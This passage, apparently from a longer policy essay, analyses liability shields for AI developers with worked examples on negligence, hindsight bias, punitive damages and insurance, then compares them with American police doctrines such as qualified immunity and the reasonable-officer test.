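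The conditional shield works much better. It makes the safeguard slightly more attractive than ordinary negligence does, so the company would pay up to $50 million for it instead of $46 million. Victims are worse off if a disaster happens despite the safeguard, because a fifth of them would have won under ordinary negligence and none get anything under the shield. The shield also works only if companies without the safeguard still face enough liability. If such a company were liable only for recklessness, it would compare $5 million with $40 million and ignore the shield.

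The last row shows a company too poor to pay for the harm it causes, which economists call judgment-proof. A company with $2 billion loses $2 billion whether the disaster costs $3 billion or $10 billion, so it ignores any harm beyond that. The conditional shield would change nothing, because the company would still compare $10 million with $40 million. For the safeguard to be worth buying, a company would need about $8.7 billion under the negligence figures and $5 billion under strict liability. Even a very rich developer would be judgment-proof in a large enough disaster, so liability is weakest for the harms that worry AI safety researchers most.

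### Too much caution

Liability can also push a company to spend too much. Suppose the company has bought the safeguard, and a further measure costing $15 million would halve the remaining 0.2% risk. That would prevent $10 million of expected harm, so the measure isn't worth its cost.

Now suppose jurors are much more demanding. They would find the company negligent 90% of the time without the further measure and only 10% of the time with it. Without it, the company expects to pay 0.2% × 90% × $10 billion, or $18 million. With it, the company expects to pay $15 million plus 0.1% × 10% × $10 billion, or $16 million. The company buys the measure and wastes $5 million. In AI, the waste might be a long delay that keeps a useful model from medical researchers, or filters that block harmless questions about viruses.

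The two examples point in opposite directions, although both involve a negligence rule and an uncertain court. *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1984) examines how companies respond to this uncertainty. A companion working paper by the same economists, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), contains the mathematics.

Let x be how risky a company's conduct is, G(x) its gain from that conduct, H(x) the expected harm to other people, and F(x) the probability that a court would find the conduct too risky. If a company that loses in court pays for the whole harm, its expected profit is:

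G(x) − F(x) × H(x)

Society does best at the level x*, where a little more risk adds exactly as much harm as gain. If the company goes slightly beyond that level, its profit changes at the rate:

[1 − F(x*)] × H′(x*) − F′(x*) × H(x*)

The marks after H and F denote rates of change. The first part of the expression is the share of the extra harm that the company expects not to pay for, which encourages it to take more risk. The second part is the added chance of losing in court, multiplied by the whole harm. This part discourages risk, because a company that falls slightly short of the required care pays for all the harm, including harm that a careful company might also have caused. The company takes too little care if the first part is larger and too much if the second is larger.

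The $40 million safeguard saved the company $46 million in expected damages, which can be split the same way. If the odds of losing had stayed at 50%, the safeguard would have saved the company $40 million, half of what it saved society. The fall in the odds from 50% to 20% saved another $6 million. For the $15 million measure, the corresponding savings are $9 million and $8 million. The $17 million total is more than the measure's price, which is more than its real benefit.

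The working paper shows that over-caution is most likely when a large expected harm remains even at the right level of care. A model that might contribute to a catastrophe fits that description, as long as its developer can pay the damages. The result also depends on how courts calculate damages. If courts charged a careless company only for the harm it caused beyond what a careful company would have caused, uncertainty would lead only to too little care.

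A legislature worried about over-caution could lower damages instead of granting immunity. Calfee and Craswell show that reducing damages by some fraction is sometimes the right correction. In the example, cutting them by an eighth would be enough to stop the company from buying the wasteful measure, and victims would still have a claim.

Their model assumes that a penalty follows automatically once a court finds a violation, but enforcers choose their cases. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) points out that regulators with limited resources may concentrate on egregious violations, which are easier to prove and may bring larger recoveries. A developer with a borderline safety decision would then have little to fear from a state attorney general. Over-caution is more plausible when thousands of injured people can sue.

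### Judging after the event

The 90% figure may be realistic even for a company that had already bought a good safeguard. Jurors would decide the case after a disaster, and many of them might find it hard to believe that the disaster had once looked unlikely.

In an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski, 76 Stanford undergraduates each watched a half-hour slide show with recorded testimony about a drawbridge in Duluth. The city could hire an operator to watch the bridge in winter, when debris might get stuck underneath and cause a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cause $1 million in damage, so hiring was justified if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

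The researchers varied only when the decision took place. One group acted as a city committee deciding whether to hire the operator. A second group acted as jurors in a lawsuit after the city had decided not to hire one and a flood had damaged a bakery. A third group heard the same trial, but the judge warned them about hindsight and asked them to think of ways events could have turned out differently.

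Only 24% of the committee group chose to hire the operator. On essentially the same evidence, 57.7% of the jurors without a warning found the city negligent for not hiring one. The warning made almost no difference, since 56% of the jurors who received it also found the city negligent. American courts tell jurors to set hindsight aside when judging a police officer's use of force, and this result gives some reason to doubt that the instruction works.

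The authors acknowledge that the experiment has limits. The participants were students who did not deliberate with each other and received no instruction on the burden of proof. A committee meeting may also put people in a different frame of mind from a trial. The authors reply that every group had to base its decision on the probability of a flood, and that the jurors gave higher estimates. They add that most cases settle, which makes lawyers' predictions important, and that lawyers are probably subject to hindsight bias too.

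The jurors may also have been closer to the truth than the committee. Kamin and Rachlinski accept that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened. A bad outcome can also be evidence about the quality of a decision, and *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticizes courts for failing to consider systematically when it is. Suppose an outsider thinks before release that a model's risk of causing a disaster is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1%. After a disaster, the higher figure is five times as likely as the lower one. A juror who then becomes more suspicious of the company's risk estimate is reasoning well, but it would be a mistake to assume that the company could have known the higher figure at the time.

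How hindsight bias affects a developer depends on what else is distorting its decision. Suppose that in the original example the bias raises the chance of a negligence finding from 50% to 80% without the safeguard, and from 20% to 50% with it. The expected costs become $80 million and $50 million, which gives the company a much stronger reason to buy the safeguard than before. Here the bias makes up for part of the harm that the company would otherwise avoid paying for. For the $15 million measure, the bias would encourage waste. Anyone who argues for a shield because of hindsight bias therefore needs to show that developers are too careful overall, after allowing for victims who can't prove causation and companies that can't pay.

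A reasonableness safe harbor is also a poor remedy for hindsight bias, because somebody must still decide after the disaster whether the judgment was reasonable. The drawbridge jurors were already supposed to consider only what the city knew when it made its decision. A safe harbor avoids the bias only if somebody decides whether the judgment is reasonable before release, for example by approving the safeguard, or if protection depends on a simple fact, such as whether the company ran a particular test.

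### Punishing the company that studied the risk

A second group of experiments concerns the company's own paperwork. Punitive damages are money a defendant pays on top of compensation, as punishment, and courts generally reserve them for recklessness or worse. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after six people suffered severe burns in a Chevrolet Malibu. The evidence included a 1973 memo in which a GM engineer valued each death at $200,000 and calculated that preventing fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. According to the plaintiffs, moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car.

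Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, asked whether jurors punish companies for doing this kind of calculation at all. He gave 489 jury-eligible people one version each of a story about a car with a dangerous electrical system. In the versions relevant here, the company could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing the design for $40 million, or $4 million per life, but it chose not to, and people died. Participants learned that a court had already awarded each victim's family $800,000 in compensation, then decided whether to add punitive damages.

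A sequel with 206 people tested whether a different account of the analysis would help the company. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, reports the results of both studies:

| What the company had done | Share favoring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis of costs and risks | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis that valued each life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
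| Analysis that valued each life at $3 million, as the federal car safety regulator did | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer that the company never used (sequel) | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar studies had improved safety (sequel) | 76% | $1 million |

The company that put the highest value on life received the largest punishment. Viscusi suggests that jurors took the company's figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it. The abstract of his original article reports that analyzing the risk made punitive damages more frequent, but his 2015 article reports that only the amounts increased.

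These results matter to AI developers because a written risk assessment also records a danger the company knew about, the options it considered and its reason for not choosing the safest one. In another case against General Motors, over a fatal pickup truck fire, jurors who had seen the company's analysis kept saying that "they knew". A test report in which staff concluded that they could not rule out an AI model helping with a biological weapon would invite the same reaction. California's exception for honest statements would not keep such a report away from a jury in a victim's lawsuit.

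There are good reasons not to read too much into the experiments. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, finds the result unsurprising given the public anger at Ford for deciding, based on a similar calculation, not to make an eleven-dollar change to its Pinto. Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, a review of a book on punitive damages that Viscusi co-wrote, argues that jurors may simply have different values from economists. When lives are at stake, they may think a company should take any reasonably practicable precaution, even one that costs slightly more than the harm it prevents. ExxonMobil paid for part of the book's research, though Feigenson declined to hold that against the book.

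The company in the story may also have made the wrong decision. It refused to spend $4 million per life saved, which was correct by the regulator's figure of $3 million. But Viscusi criticizes General Motors for using a low value, and economists' estimates from around 2000 were about $7 million. By that measure the design change was worth making. Participants therefore had some reason to think the company careless, but that doesn't explain why they punished it more for doing the analysis.

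Actual punitive awards are also much less common than the experiments suggest. Feigenson cites a study of 74 counties between 1988 and 1990, in which juries awarded punitive damages in 4.5% of the civil cases they decided. The rate is low partly because most lawsuits are nothing like the stories in the experiments, but a disaster traced to an AI model would be more like those stories than like a typical lawsuit.

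Leaving the decision to a judge might help a little. Viscusi, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, found that jurors made their worst errors about unlikely events with very large losses, and that judges did better. But in an experiment that Feigenson describes, some 90 judges considered an airline that had declined to make a $2,000 repair because the expected harm was only $1,500. About 30% favored punitive damages overall, and 69% did when the accident had killed 290 people. Judges are therefore most like jurors when losses are very large, which is when AI developers want protection. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, rejected hindsight bias as a reason to reform punitive damages.

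### What kind of shield the experiments support

Viscusi proposes a narrow safe harbor for a company's cost-benefit analysis. If the company followed the federal government's procedures for weighing costs and benefits, and used the government's value for a life, plaintiffs could not introduce the analysis as evidence, but the company could introduce it in its own defense. The company would lose this protection if the analysis had favored a safety feature that it left out. Victims could still sue and prove carelessness in other ways.

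This proposal fits the evidence much better than a recklessness threshold. The participants in the car experiments were deciding on punitive damages, for which the usual test is recklessness, and they treated the company's analysis as proof that it had consciously ignored a risk. A law that held developers liable only for recklessness would therefore still expose them to the use of their documents that they fear most. It could even increase their incentive not to assess risks. Suppose a written assessment raises the chance of a recklessness finding from 5% to 30% for the company without the safeguard. Its expected liability rises from $5 million to $30 million, so it saves an expected $25 million by not writing the assessment.

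Applying the proposal to AI would be difficult. Car companies have crash statistics and an official value for a life. AI developers can use the same value, but they have no settled method for estimating the chance that a chatbot's answers would help someone build a weapon. A legislature could protect only honest attempts to make the estimate, but the parties would then argue about whether an attempt was honest. Protecting the analysis would also remove what may be the only good evidence that the company was careless.

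### Reasons not to look

In the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ramakrishnan argues that courts should govern AI mainly through negligence, but also warns that the threat of lawsuits will discourage frontier AI developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their models. This problem is worse in AI than in most industries because society relies heavily on developers to discover those dangers. On this view, liability after the fact is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

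Suppose the company in the worked example has bought the $40 million safeguard and could now commission a study of whether the remaining risk is serious. If an ambiguous result would raise its chance of losing in court from 20% to 60%, the study adds $8 million to its expected liability, on top of the price of the study. The company will commission the study only if the information is worth more to it than that total, even though the public might benefit far more.

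Viscusi offers the car industry as a precedent. Carmakers did detailed studies of risk and cost in the 1970s and 1980s, and juries punished them for it. In 2014 General Motors recalled millions of cars over ignition switches linked to 13 documented deaths. The 315-page report of an investigation mentioned no safety study of the switch. Staff had instructions to avoid the word "defect", and they used the term "GM nod" for agreeing in a meeting to fix a problem that nobody intended to fix. Viscusi thinks fear of juries probably explains the shift away from detailed safety studies, but large companies can neglect safety for many reasons, and one company's history can't show which of them was responsible.

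The record in AI so far is more encouraging. In 2025, developers disclosed that they couldn't rule out their models helping people develop weapons, though no law shielded them from lawsuits by injured people. They may behave differently after the first large verdict. But a company that fails to test also takes a legal risk, because skipping an obvious test is good evidence of negligence. Liability discourages testing only when a bad result would hurt the company more in court than having no result.

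Ramakrishnan's article calls for regulation before release, in which government bodies or credibly neutral experts make sure developers investigate and reduce the risks. It does not conclude that developers need immunity. If a law requires a study, a company can't avoid the liability by declining to commission it. The company might still design the study to find as little as possible, so the outside experts would need some say in its design.

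The article's argument for negligence over strict liability also applies to over-caution. A developer doesn't receive all the benefits of its model, but negligence law can count the benefits to others. Suppose that releasing the model would earn the developer $50 million and give patients and researchers another $100 million in benefits that it can't charge for. Under strict liability, the safeguard and the expected claims would cost it $60 million, so it would cancel a release that was good for society. Under negligence, it would pay $44 million and go ahead. Ordinary negligence law therefore already does part of what a shield is meant to do, which is to let developers take worthwhile risks.

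### Stopping at the edge

Legal protection can also change what developers do after they qualify for it. *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks* (Morse, 2016) compares safe harbors with sure shipwrecks, rules that identify conduct as certainly unlawful. Both leave everything else to a vaguer standard. Morse argues that they create different incentives, described in the title of a short 2015 notice of the article as *convergence versus bunching*.

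In the worked example, a safe harbor for companies that buy the $40 million safeguard would give developers that would otherwise have done less a reason to buy it. It would also give developers that would otherwise have done more a reason to stop there, because further spending would no longer reduce their liability. Stopping there is good when the next measure would cost $15 million and prevent $10 million of harm. But if a different measure prevented $10 million of harm and cost only $5 million, the safe harbor would lead a company to leave it out, even though the company would have bought it when facing the demanding jurors.

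A sure shipwreck would instead make it always negligent to release a model without the safeguard. Careless developers would have to add the safeguard, but careful ones would have no new reason to cut back to that minimum, because a jury could still find that they should have done more. Developers would rightly complain that they had no certainty. Whether that uncertainty is worth keeping depends on how quickly good safety measures change. A safe harbor written in 2026 for developers who use the safeguard might, two years later, protect companies that use an obsolete filter.

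Morse later argued that a safe harbor can also cause collateral harm to companies outside it, especially when intermediaries apply it, because they dislike uncertainty and have to watch their costs. For AI, the intermediaries might include auditors, investors or insurers. A small developer might have a better way to prevent misuse than the one on the official list. If its insurer covered only companies that used the listed method, the developer would have to switch to the worse method to get coverage, even though the statute didn't require it.

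### What insurers could add

Insurance could still solve part of the problem of developers that are too poor to pay damages. Suppose the company with $2 billion had to buy enough insurance to cover a $10 billion disaster, and the insurer charged a premium equal to the claims it expected to pay. Under the negligence figures, the premium would be $50 million without the safeguard and $4 million with it. The company would then buy the safeguard, as a rich developer would, because the safeguard and the lower premium together would cost $44 million. It would not buy that much insurance voluntarily, because its expected loss without insurance is only $10 million, and the rest of the loss falls on the victims.

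*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists ways an insurer can influence a company besides setting premiums, including monitoring the company, refusing to cover it unless it follows certain practices, paying for safety research and lobbying for stricter regulation. Insurance reduces harm only if these efforts outweigh moral hazard, which is the tendency of people to take less care when somebody else will pay for their mistakes.

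Insurers in other industries have a mixed record on safety. They have sometimes enforced safety codes and spread good practices, but they have also underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged policyholders to comply only on paper or hide information. Trout argues that insurance works best for catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, because customers don't punish the company for those risks as they would for a defective product. An attack using an AI model would fall into this category.

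Trout concludes that a good result is unlikely without government intervention. The article proposes a narrow requirement that a few major developers insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through a single specialized insurer that they own jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it owns alone, since the risk would stay with the developer. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although the company did not fund the research.

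An insurer would still have to estimate a risk that the developer's own testers could not estimate. It would have an advantage, because it could see confidential results from several developers and would lose its own money if it guessed too low. But catastrophes are rare, so it might collect premiums for many years before learning that it had charged too little.

The design of a liability shield would also affect whether insurance worked. If developers were liable only for recklessness, the fair premium for the company without the safeguard would fall from $50 million to $5 million. The insurer would have much less reason to insist on the safeguard, and no discount it could offer would cover the safeguard's cost. There might also be nothing left to insure. Trout lists refusing claims that arise from gross negligence as one way for insurers to control moral hazard, and a policy with that exclusion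 would cover only claims that the shield had already blocked. Trout finds that insurance fits best with the opposite approach, in which the developer is liable without proof of fault and the insurer decides in advance how much care to demand.

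## Police officers: the reasonable-officer test and qualified immunity

American police officers often use force before they know whom they are dealing with, and two rules protect them when they turn out to be wrong. The objective reasonableness test determines whether the force was unlawful by comparing it with what a reasonable person in the officer's position would have done. Qualified immunity can spare the officer from paying damages even if the force was unlawful. Judges developed both rules largely in suits under Section 1983, the federal statute that lets people sue state and local officials for violating their constitutional rights.

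### The reasonable officer

According to FindLaw, the leading case began when a diabetic man named Graham felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a convenience store for orange juice. He saw a long line and hurried out. Connor, a police officer, found this suspicious and stopped the friend's car. Officers handcuffed Graham and injured him before they learned that nothing had happened at the store.

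In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court held that courts must judge an officer's use of force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer at the scene, not with "the 20/20 vision of hindsight". The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether the officers had acted reasonably.

Training material from FLETC, the federal government's police training agency, explains that the officer's actual beliefs are irrelevant. Connor may have honestly thought that Graham was a shoplifter, but a court asks only whether a reasonable officer could have thought so. The officer's motives, good or bad, therefore don't affect the outcome. By contrast, California's exception for AI developers' statements requires good faith as well as reasonableness.

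The reasonable-officer test is a standard of conduct, much like negligence, and an officer who passes it has done nothing wrong. Its main addition to the ordinary idea of reasonableness is an instruction to ignore hindsight, and a similar instruction barely affected the jurors in the drawbridge experiment.

Until recently, some federal appeals courts also limited the evidence to the moment when the officer felt threatened. Weil's *Supreme Court Unanimously Rejects Fifth Circuit's "Moment of the Threat" Doctrine*, a commentary by a law firm that filed a brief against this rule, lists four regional circuits that used it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025).

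Roberto Felix, an officer patrolling a highway near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. Felix told him to get out of the car, but Barnes restarted the engine. As the car began to move, Felix jumped onto its doorsill. His head was above the roof, so he couldn't see inside. He fired two shots, the first two seconds after he jumped on, and killed Barnes. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, when an officer clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life, and ruled for Felix. One appeals judge wrote that he would have found the shooting unreasonable if he could have considered the whole encounter.

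Justice Kagan wrote for the Court that the inquiry "has no time limit", though the moment of the shooting will often matter most. Looking further back can help either side. In an earlier case, police shot a driver whose car had almost stopped, and the justices found the shooting justified partly because he had been fleeing for the previous five minutes, sometimes at more than 100 miles per hour.

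The justices did not decide whether Felix had acted reasonably, or whether an officer's own mistake in creating the danger counts against him. Felix's lawyers argued that an officer who makes a mistake doesn't lose the right to defend himself. The counterargument is that if courts ignore how the danger arose, the law gives officers no reason to avoid jumping onto moving cars.

### Unlawful, but not clearly unlawful

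Qualified immunity in its modern form comes from *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* (1982). Officials do not owe damages unless they violated "clearly established" rights "of which a reasonable person would have known", a standard the Supreme Court repeated in *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009). In practice, the injured person usually has to find an earlier court decision that held very similar conduct unlawful. The Court has said that qualified immunity protects "all but the plainly incompetent or those who knowingly violate the law".

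Qualified immunity depends mostly on what other people have litigated, although that description makes it sound like a recklessness threshold, which would depend on what the defendant knew and ignored. Even a careless or malicious officer keeps the immunity if no court has ruled on similar conduct. Once a court has, a conscientious officer can lose it.

Schwartz's *How Qualified Immunity Fails* (2017) describes a case in which officers in Hayward, California tracked an armed robber to an eight-foot wall and, without warning, lifted their dog over it into the backyard of Jesse Porter, an 89-year-old who had nothing to do with the robbery. The dog bit his leg so badly that surgeons had to amputate it, and he died two months later. The judge found that no decision in that federal circuit had explicitly held that officers must give a warning before a dog seizes someone. Two other circuits had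 found the lack of a warning unconstitutional, while three had held that it did not by itself settle the question. The judge therefore ruled that the law was not clearly established and granted the officers immunity from the federal claims.

After such a ruling, the next officer who sends a dog over a wall can make the same argument. In 2001, the Supreme Court tried to prevent this problem by requiring judges to decide first whether the officer had violated the Constitution, and only then whether the law had been clear. Even if the officer won on the second question, the ruling would make the law clearer for everybody else. The justices worried that constitutional law would otherwise stagnate.

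In *Pearson*, the Supreme Court let judges grant immunity without first deciding whether the officers had violated the Constitution. This can leave the legal question unanswered, as it did in *Pearson* itself. Utah officers had entered a man's home without a warrant after an informant bought drugs there. The justices granted immunity because several other courts had accepted similar entries, and never decided whether this one was lawful.

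They changed the order for practical reasons. The old order forced judges and lawyers to spend time on hard constitutional questions that did not affect who won. Judges sometimes had to answer these questions with poor briefing or incomplete facts, which can produce bad law. An officer who won because the law had been unclear might also be unable to appeal the ruling that the conduct was unconstitutional, even though police would have to follow that ruling from then on.

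The risk is that courts skip the constitutional question because the law is unclear, and so leave it unclear. The research that Schwartz cites suggests that this happens sometimes. One scholar found that after *Pearson*, trial judges often still answered both questions, while appeals courts more often skipped the constitutional one. Another study found that appeals courts kept to the two steps most of the time. The appeals courts matter more here because it is usually their decisions that make law clearly established.

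The loop also affects police who never get sued, because departments use court rulings to write their rules and train their officers. After one appeals court held that a particular kind of repeated Taser use was unconstitutional, several departments in its region changed their policies. If the court had granted immunity without deciding that question, the departments would have had less reason to do so.

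### How often immunity ends a lawsuit

The Supreme Court wants qualified immunity to spare officials the burden of a lawsuit as well as the damages. Judges are supposed to dismiss weak claims before discovery, the stage when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. To test whether they do, Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, read the dockets of 1,183 suits filed against state and local police in five federal districts in 2011 and 2012, according to Jotwell, a journal of reviews by legal scholars.

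The officers could have claimed immunity in 979 of the suits. Judges dismissed 38 of those (3.9%) on immunity grounds. Only seven of the dismissals, 0.6% of all the suits, came before discovery. The other 31 came at summary judgment, when a judge rules without a trial but usually after discovery.

Schwartz offers several reasons why the number is so low. An early motion fails if the plaintiff describes a plausible violation of clear law, and later motions often fail because the two sides disagree about the facts. Even a successful motion may leave other claims in place. Cities can't claim qualified immunity, and plaintiffs often sue the city too. In the Northern District of California, they did so in 209 of the 219 suits where officers could raise immunity. In Porter's case, the judge granted immunity less than two weeks before trial, but the claims against the city kept the case going until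 it settled on the day the trial was due to start. Judges could also end weak suits on other grounds. They granted 79 early motions that raised immunity, but relied on it in only 21.

Officers raised qualified immunity in more than 37% of the suits where they could, but fewer than one motion in eleven ended the case. Each motion takes time from both sides, and Schwartz concludes that qualified immunity may add to the cost of litigation, though she did not measure the hours spent on motions or compare them with the cost of trials.

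Schwartz's count covers only suits that people filed. Lawyers may turn away clients whose cases would fail on immunity, and some of those clients may have strong claims. Alexander Reinert's interviews with lawyers who sue federal officials suggest that this happens. In *Qualified Immunity's Selection Effects*, Schwartz (2020) acknowledges that her earlier results do not rule out this effect. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Imagining a World Without Qualified Immunity, Part II*, she predicts that plaintiffs would win at about the same rate without qualified immunity. That could be true even if many more people sued, so a steady success rate would not show that the immunity had been harmless.

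### Who pays

Policing differs from the worked example, in which the company that chose whether to buy the safeguard also paid the damages. Schwartz (2014), in *Police Indemnification*, asked 70 of the largest American police agencies and 70 smaller ones for their records of settlements and judgments from 2006 to 2011. Forty-four large agencies and 37 smaller ones gave usable answers. Together they employed about a fifth of the country's police officers.

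In the large agencies, officers contributed money in 0.41% of the roughly 9,225 civil rights cases that plaintiffs won or settled. They paid 0.02% of the more than $730 million that went to plaintiffs. The median contribution was $2,250, and no officer paid more than $25,000. In the smaller agencies, officers paid nothing. Governments paid even for officers whom they had fired or prosecuted, and where state law or city policy forbade it. Officers paid none of the $3.9 million that juries awarded in punitive damages.

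Jurors may not know that governments often pay the damages awarded against officers. New York City's lawyers told one court that the city could never be liable for punitive damages, although for years the city had paid every such award against officers it represented. In a California case, a jury awarded about $4 million in punitive damages against two highway patrol officers. An appeals court cut the amount to $55,000, partly because the full sum would have ruined them. The parties then settled the whole case for $2 million, and the highway patrol paid all of it. Schwartz calls her evidence about these tactics anecdotal, but in both cases the government's lawyers benefited from the suggestion that officers would have to pay the damages themselves.

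The threat of damages therefore reaches officers only indirectly, through their employer. That could still work well, since a city can train, discipline or dismiss its officers, and no officer could afford to compensate a family for a death. But it depends on whether the payments affect the people running the police department. A Jotwell review of the study points out that a chief will probably act if a reckless officer's damages come out of the chief's own budget, but may not if the money comes from somewhere else. Schwartz's earlier research found that many departments knew little about the suits against their officers and didn't investigate the allegations unless somebody raised them separately.

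Smaller towns often buy liability insurance, which moves the cost further from the officer. Insurers have some reason to respond by raising premiums or requiring better training. They resemble the AI insurers that Trout describes, except that police suits are common enough for them to learn from past claims.

### What changed officers' behavior

If damages rarely reach officers, lawsuits should have little effect on what they do. The surveys that Schwartz collected mostly support this. In one small Pennsylvania survey, 62% of officers thought that lawsuits deter police, but at least 87% in each type of agency said that the threat of a suit was not among their top ten thoughts when they stopped somebody. Researchers in Cincinnati watched thousands of encounters and found that worries about liability did little to restrain aggressive officers. Officers who had been sued before were more aggressive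 than the others, perhaps because aggressive officers attract more suits. All these officers had immunity and an employer who paid, so the studies don't show how they would behave without either.

Narrower rules on when officers may shoot seem to have had a larger effect. Before 1985, roughly half the states allowed police to shoot any fleeing felony suspect. The rule came from English common law, from a time when felonies were few and punishable by death and police had no guns. *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) concerned an unarmed boy whom an officer shot as he fled a burglary. The Supreme Court held that an officer may shoot a fleeing suspect only with good reason to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury.

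*The Influence of the Garner Decision on Police Use of Deadly Force* (Tennenbaum, 1994) found that killings by police fell by about 16%, or around 60 a year, after the decision. Most commentators had expected little to change. The study used 4,733 deaths that police agencies had reported to the FBI between 1976 and 1988, and a statistical model that separated the effect of the decision from existing trends. It also compared these deaths with the total number of murders, so that a general decline in violence would not be mistaken for an effect of the ruling.

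Police killings fell more in states whose laws *Garner* had invalidated, which is good evidence that the decision mattered. But killings also fell in other states, and the decline was not limited to shootings of people running away. The ruling may have made police more cautious in general, or something else that happened around 1985 may explain part of the drop. Reporting to the FBI was also voluntary, so the counts may be incomplete.

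State legislatures did little to change officers' conduct. About five years after the decision, two other researchers found that only four of the 22 affected states had amended their statutes. In the other 18, only two attorneys general had officially told police about the ruling. The change probably came through police departments, the news or both.

In August 1972, the New York City police department changed its own rules to ban warning shots and most shooting at moving vehicles, and told officers to try every other reasonable option before firing. It also set up a review board under its highest-ranking officer to investigate every shot. The board could recommend discipline, retraining, transfer or referral to a prosecutor.

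Fyfe (1978), in *Administrative Interventions Upon Police Shooting Discretion*, analyzed the reports that officers had to file between 1971 and 1975. The number of officers who fired their guns fell from 18.4 a week before the rule change to 12.9 after it. The biggest drop was in officers shooting to stop a crime or an escape, from 3.9 a week to 0.6. Shootings in defense of life fell by much less. Fewer officers died or were seriously injured, although police had argued that such rules would make them hesitate when they needed to shoot. Arrests for violent felonies kept rising, so officers had not stopped confronting suspects.

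The comparison period was short because the department had no good records from before 1971. Shootings also rose sharply just before the rules began and might have fallen back without them. That can't fully explain the drop, since the 448 incidents in 1975 were well below the 630 in 1971.

Fyfe also found that after the ban on warning shots, many more officers reported firing into the air by accident, often saying they had "tripped on curbs" while chasing someone. The board usually recommended discipline for a warning shot but only retraining for an accident. Fyfe thought the officers had probably changed their reports more than their behavior.

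Later work supports the main result. Fyfe (1988), in *Police Shooting*, found that differences between ten large jurisdictions seemed to depend on police department policies rather than outside conditions such as crime. White's *Assessing the Impact of Administrative Policy on Use of Deadly Force*, a study of Philadelphia, describes a considerable body of research with similar findings. PERF (2020), a police research organization, attributes the drop in New York to the ban on shooting at vehicles. That is too specific, because the ban took effect at the same time as the other rules and the review board, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

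Several states have since changed the law. Colorado's 2020 law lets people sue officers in state court without a qualified immunity defense. An officer who did not reasonably and in good faith believe that the conduct was lawful can owe 5% of the judgment, up to $25,000. New Mexico's 2021 law also removes the defense, but people must sue public bodies instead of individual officers. California's 2019 law changed the rule for officers' conduct, allowing deadly force only when they reasonably believe it is necessary to defend a life.

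Schwartz's findings suggest that removing the immunity would change little for officers personally, because their employers already pay. Colorado's requirement that officers pay a small share themselves might change more, and its limit equals the largest contribution she found. A simple before-and-after comparison wouldn't settle this, because Colorado's legislature passed the law weeks after the murder of George Floyd, and the same law required body cameras and banned chokeholds.

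### The case for protecting officers

Defenders of these protections first point out that officers often have to decide quickly. Justice Kavanaugh's separate opinion in *Barnes*, joined by three other justices, describes an officer's options when a driver pulls away from a traffic stop. Letting the driver go may leave a dangerous person free and encourage others to flee. Police chases reportedly killed more than 500 bystanders between 2017 and 2022. Shooting at the tires often fails and may cause a crash, and jumping onto the car is dangerous. Kavanaugh argues that judges should keep these risks in mind when they review a choice that an officer had seconds to make.

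This is a strong argument for judging force from the officer's position. The trade publication Police1 makes a similar argument against a "necessary" standard, noting that federal courts have declined to ask whether an officer should have tried an alternative first. But the argument from pressure does little to support qualified immunity, since the *Graham* test already takes the pressure into account. An officer needs immunity only if the force was unreasonable even after that allowance.

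Qualified immunity also covers officials who had plenty of time to decide, so its justification must be something other than the need to act quickly. In 2011, the Supreme Court granted it to John Ashcroft, a former attorney general, over a claim that he had authorized prosecutors to misuse a law for detaining witnesses.

In *Harlow*, the justices gave four reasons for qualified immunity: lawsuits are expensive, they distract officials from public work, fear of them could make officials timid, and good people might refuse public jobs. The expense of paying damages is the easiest to check. Reason's *The Fear That Abolishing Qualified Immunity Would Expose Cops* relies on Schwartz's figures to call the prospect of personal ruin a red herring.

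Officers' fear of lawsuits doesn't always match the figures, though. Some cities decide whether to pay only after the trial, so an officer may spend years not knowing who will pay. Officers also worry about promotions, depositions and explaining a lawsuit to a mortgage lender. The law professor John Jeffries taught police at the FBI's academy for more than twenty years and noticed how much they hated the idea of being sued, even when they were confident they wouldn't have to pay.

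Schwartz cites news reports in which police officials give many reasons for their shortage of applicants but don't mention lawsuits. This is fairly weak evidence that lawsuits don't deter applicants, because qualified immunity would already have protected them. Still, the Court has never cited any evidence for the opposite view.

Defenders could make a better argument than the ones in *Harlow*. The immunity limits what taxpayers owe for mistakes that no court had warned against. Judges may also recognize new rights more readily if their rulings don't immediately cost cities money. But that benefit arises only if judges decide whether the conduct was unlawful, which *Pearson* lets them avoid.

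### What carries over to a company that deliberates for weeks

The company with the inconclusive biology tests does not have to decide in two seconds whether to release its model. It can run another study, ask outside experts or give the model to a small group first. Kavanaugh's argument doesn't apply to that decision, though it might apply to an engineer who sees an attack in progress and has minutes to decide whether to shut a model down for millions of users.

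The rule against hindsight carries over to AI companies. A court should ask what the company had reason to believe at the time, just as it asks what an officer knew. But unlike an officer on a doorsill, a company with several weeks to decide can usually find out much more, so the court must also ask what a reasonable developer would have found out before deciding.

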